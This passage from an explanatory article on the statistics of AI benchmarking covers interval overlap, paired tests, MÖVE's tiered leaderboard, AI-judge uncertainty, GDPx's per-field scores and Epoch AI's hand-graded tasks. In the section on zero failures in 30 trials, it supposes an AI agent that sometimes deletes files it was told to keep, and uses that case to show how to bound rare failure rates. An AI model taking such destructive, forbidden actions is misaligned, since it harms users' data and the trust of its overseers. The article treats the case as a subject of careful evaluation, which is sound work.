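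Longjohn and colleagues therefore draw 83.4% intervals when they compare models. These extend 1.385 standard errors either side, so two of them just touch at a gap of $2.77\,s$. This method works only if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as is typical for models that take the same test, a gap of $1.96\,s$ is significant, and 67% intervals would be needed. Longjohn and colleagues think it is better to report an interval for each difference, corrected for the number of comparisons.

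A nonsignificant difference doesn't prove a tie either. The interval for A's lead over B includes zero, but it also includes a 15-point lead. To argue that two models are practically equal, a tester has to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. For a margin of 3 points, this would take about 850 items if the models disagreed on 20% of them, even if their scores were exactly equal.

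### The tiers in MÖVE

A German benchmark from June 2026 shows what happens when a leaderboard takes its uncertainty seriously. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models on German-language tasks relevant to public administration. They resampled the items to get a 95% interval for each score, and put every model whose interval overlapped the leader's into the top tier:

| Task | Typical width of interval | Neighbouring pairs with no overlap | Models in top tier |
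| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarisation | 1.5 points | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Question answering | 2.8 points | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 3.7 points | 1 of 38 | 7 |
| All three combined | 1.6 points | 6 of 38 | 10 |

Mistral-Large-3 is the clear winner at summarisation. In question answering, the leader shares its tier with 15 other models, so a public office could choose among the 16 by energy use or transparency, as Dalerci and colleagues recommend, and probably lose little performance. They also say that the summarisation ranking is meaningful down to individual positions. That seems too strong, because the intervals overlap in 31 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models.

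However, checking whether intervals overlap can miss real differences between models. All the models answered the same items, so paired comparisons would probably shrink the top tier for question answering. With intervals 2.8 points wide, a model has to trail the leader by about 2.8 points to leave the tier. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 1.4 points would be significant in a single planned paired comparison.

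The size of a tier also depends on what the score is meant to represent. MÖVE gives each data set equal weight, so the noise in its smaller sets, which Dalerci and colleagues wrote for German administration, has a large effect. Weighting the data sets by their number of items would narrow the intervals by 56% to 68% and cut the top tier from 16 models to 4 in question answering. But the score would then mostly reflect older public data sets, which are less relevant to German offices and more likely to have leaked into training data. Dalerci and colleagues kept the equal weights. Removing their own sets moved 16 of the 39 models by at least five places in question answering, so the choice of data matters a lot.

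Several of MÖVE's measures rely on one AI judge, GPT-4o Mini, and its intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge. When Dalerci and colleagues had three judges grade the same 200 answers, the judges differed from one another two to four times as much as GPT-4o Mini differed from itself on repeated runs. GPT-4o Mini also came first in the combined ranking. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant evidence that judges favour their own answers, but each judge had only 40 of its own answers in the sample, so they could easily have missed a modest bias.

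### Decisions a short test can support

Forty items are enough for some purposes. If a task needs a model that is right at least 70% of the time, E can be ruled out, since the upper end of its interval is 45%. A short test can also reveal a large change. Suppose D were an updated version of A. It would have missed 12 items that A got right and gotten right only one that A missed, which is strong evidence that the update made the model worse. If this were the only planned comparison, no correction for multiple comparisons would be needed. A developer could run such a test after every update to look for sudden drops.

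The same 40 items can't identify the best of A, B and C. If the true gap between two models is 2 points and they disagree on 16% of items, the better one will score higher only about 62% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. A buyer who has to choose one can still reasonably pick A, but the result doesn't justify announcing that A is the best model.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that splitting a larger benchmark into subjects creates many short tests. GDPx, released in November 2026, has 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology, or about 19 per field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) name GPT-6.2 Astra the overall winner but call it bad at software engineering. If a model had a true score of 50% in every field, on tasks marked pass or fail, each field's score would have a standard error of 11.5 points. The worst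 of the 11 scores would typically be about 18 points too low, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Astra's weakness may well be real, but luck is an unlikely explanation only when a field's score is far below the others.

### No failures in 30 trials

Short tests are especially weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a tester gives an AI agent 30 tasks to see whether it ever deletes files it was told to keep, and it never does. If the agent had probability $p$ of deleting such files on each task, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{30}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 9.5%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. An agent with a failure rate of 5% would pass the test 21% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 1% would pass 74% of the time.

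For $n$ trials without a failure, the upper limit is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

With one failure in 30 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 15%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take 473 trials with one failure, instead of 299 with none. Comparing two agents is also difficult with so few tasks. If one fails on three of 30 tasks and the other on none, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.25.

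The trials also have to resemble the situations in which the agent will work, and repeating the same few tasks adds little variety. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks produce 300 results, but if the agent deletes files only in circumstances that none of the 30 tasks includes, all 300 will look safe. An upper limit of 1% would then apply at best to those 30 tasks. Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high for a widely used product, since it means 100 failures in every 10,000 tasks.

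### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The same arithmetic applies when a model never succeeds. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and its staff grade the results by hand. In the October 2026 round, six models each had one attempt at each of 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this means the models' work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's, not that they completed 65% of the tasks. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work.

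No acceptable results in 11 attempts gives a 95% upper limit of 24% on the share of similar tasks that a model could do to Epoch's standard. This is enough to conclude that the model can't yet take over this kind of work. But Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The limit therefore applies to the work left after removing what AI could already do, and AI may be able to handle a larger share of Epoch's work overall.

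In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two models and four others. Again, none met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

A test with 11 tasks, like the one in October, is a weak basis for ranking models. Suppose one model led another by an average of 10 points. The lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the differences between their scores on each task had a standard deviation below about 15 points. Two or three tasks on which one model did very badly could push the standard deviation above that. Counting each grading criterion as a separate trial would make the lead look more certain than it is, because a single early mistake can cause a model to miss many of the criteria for a task.
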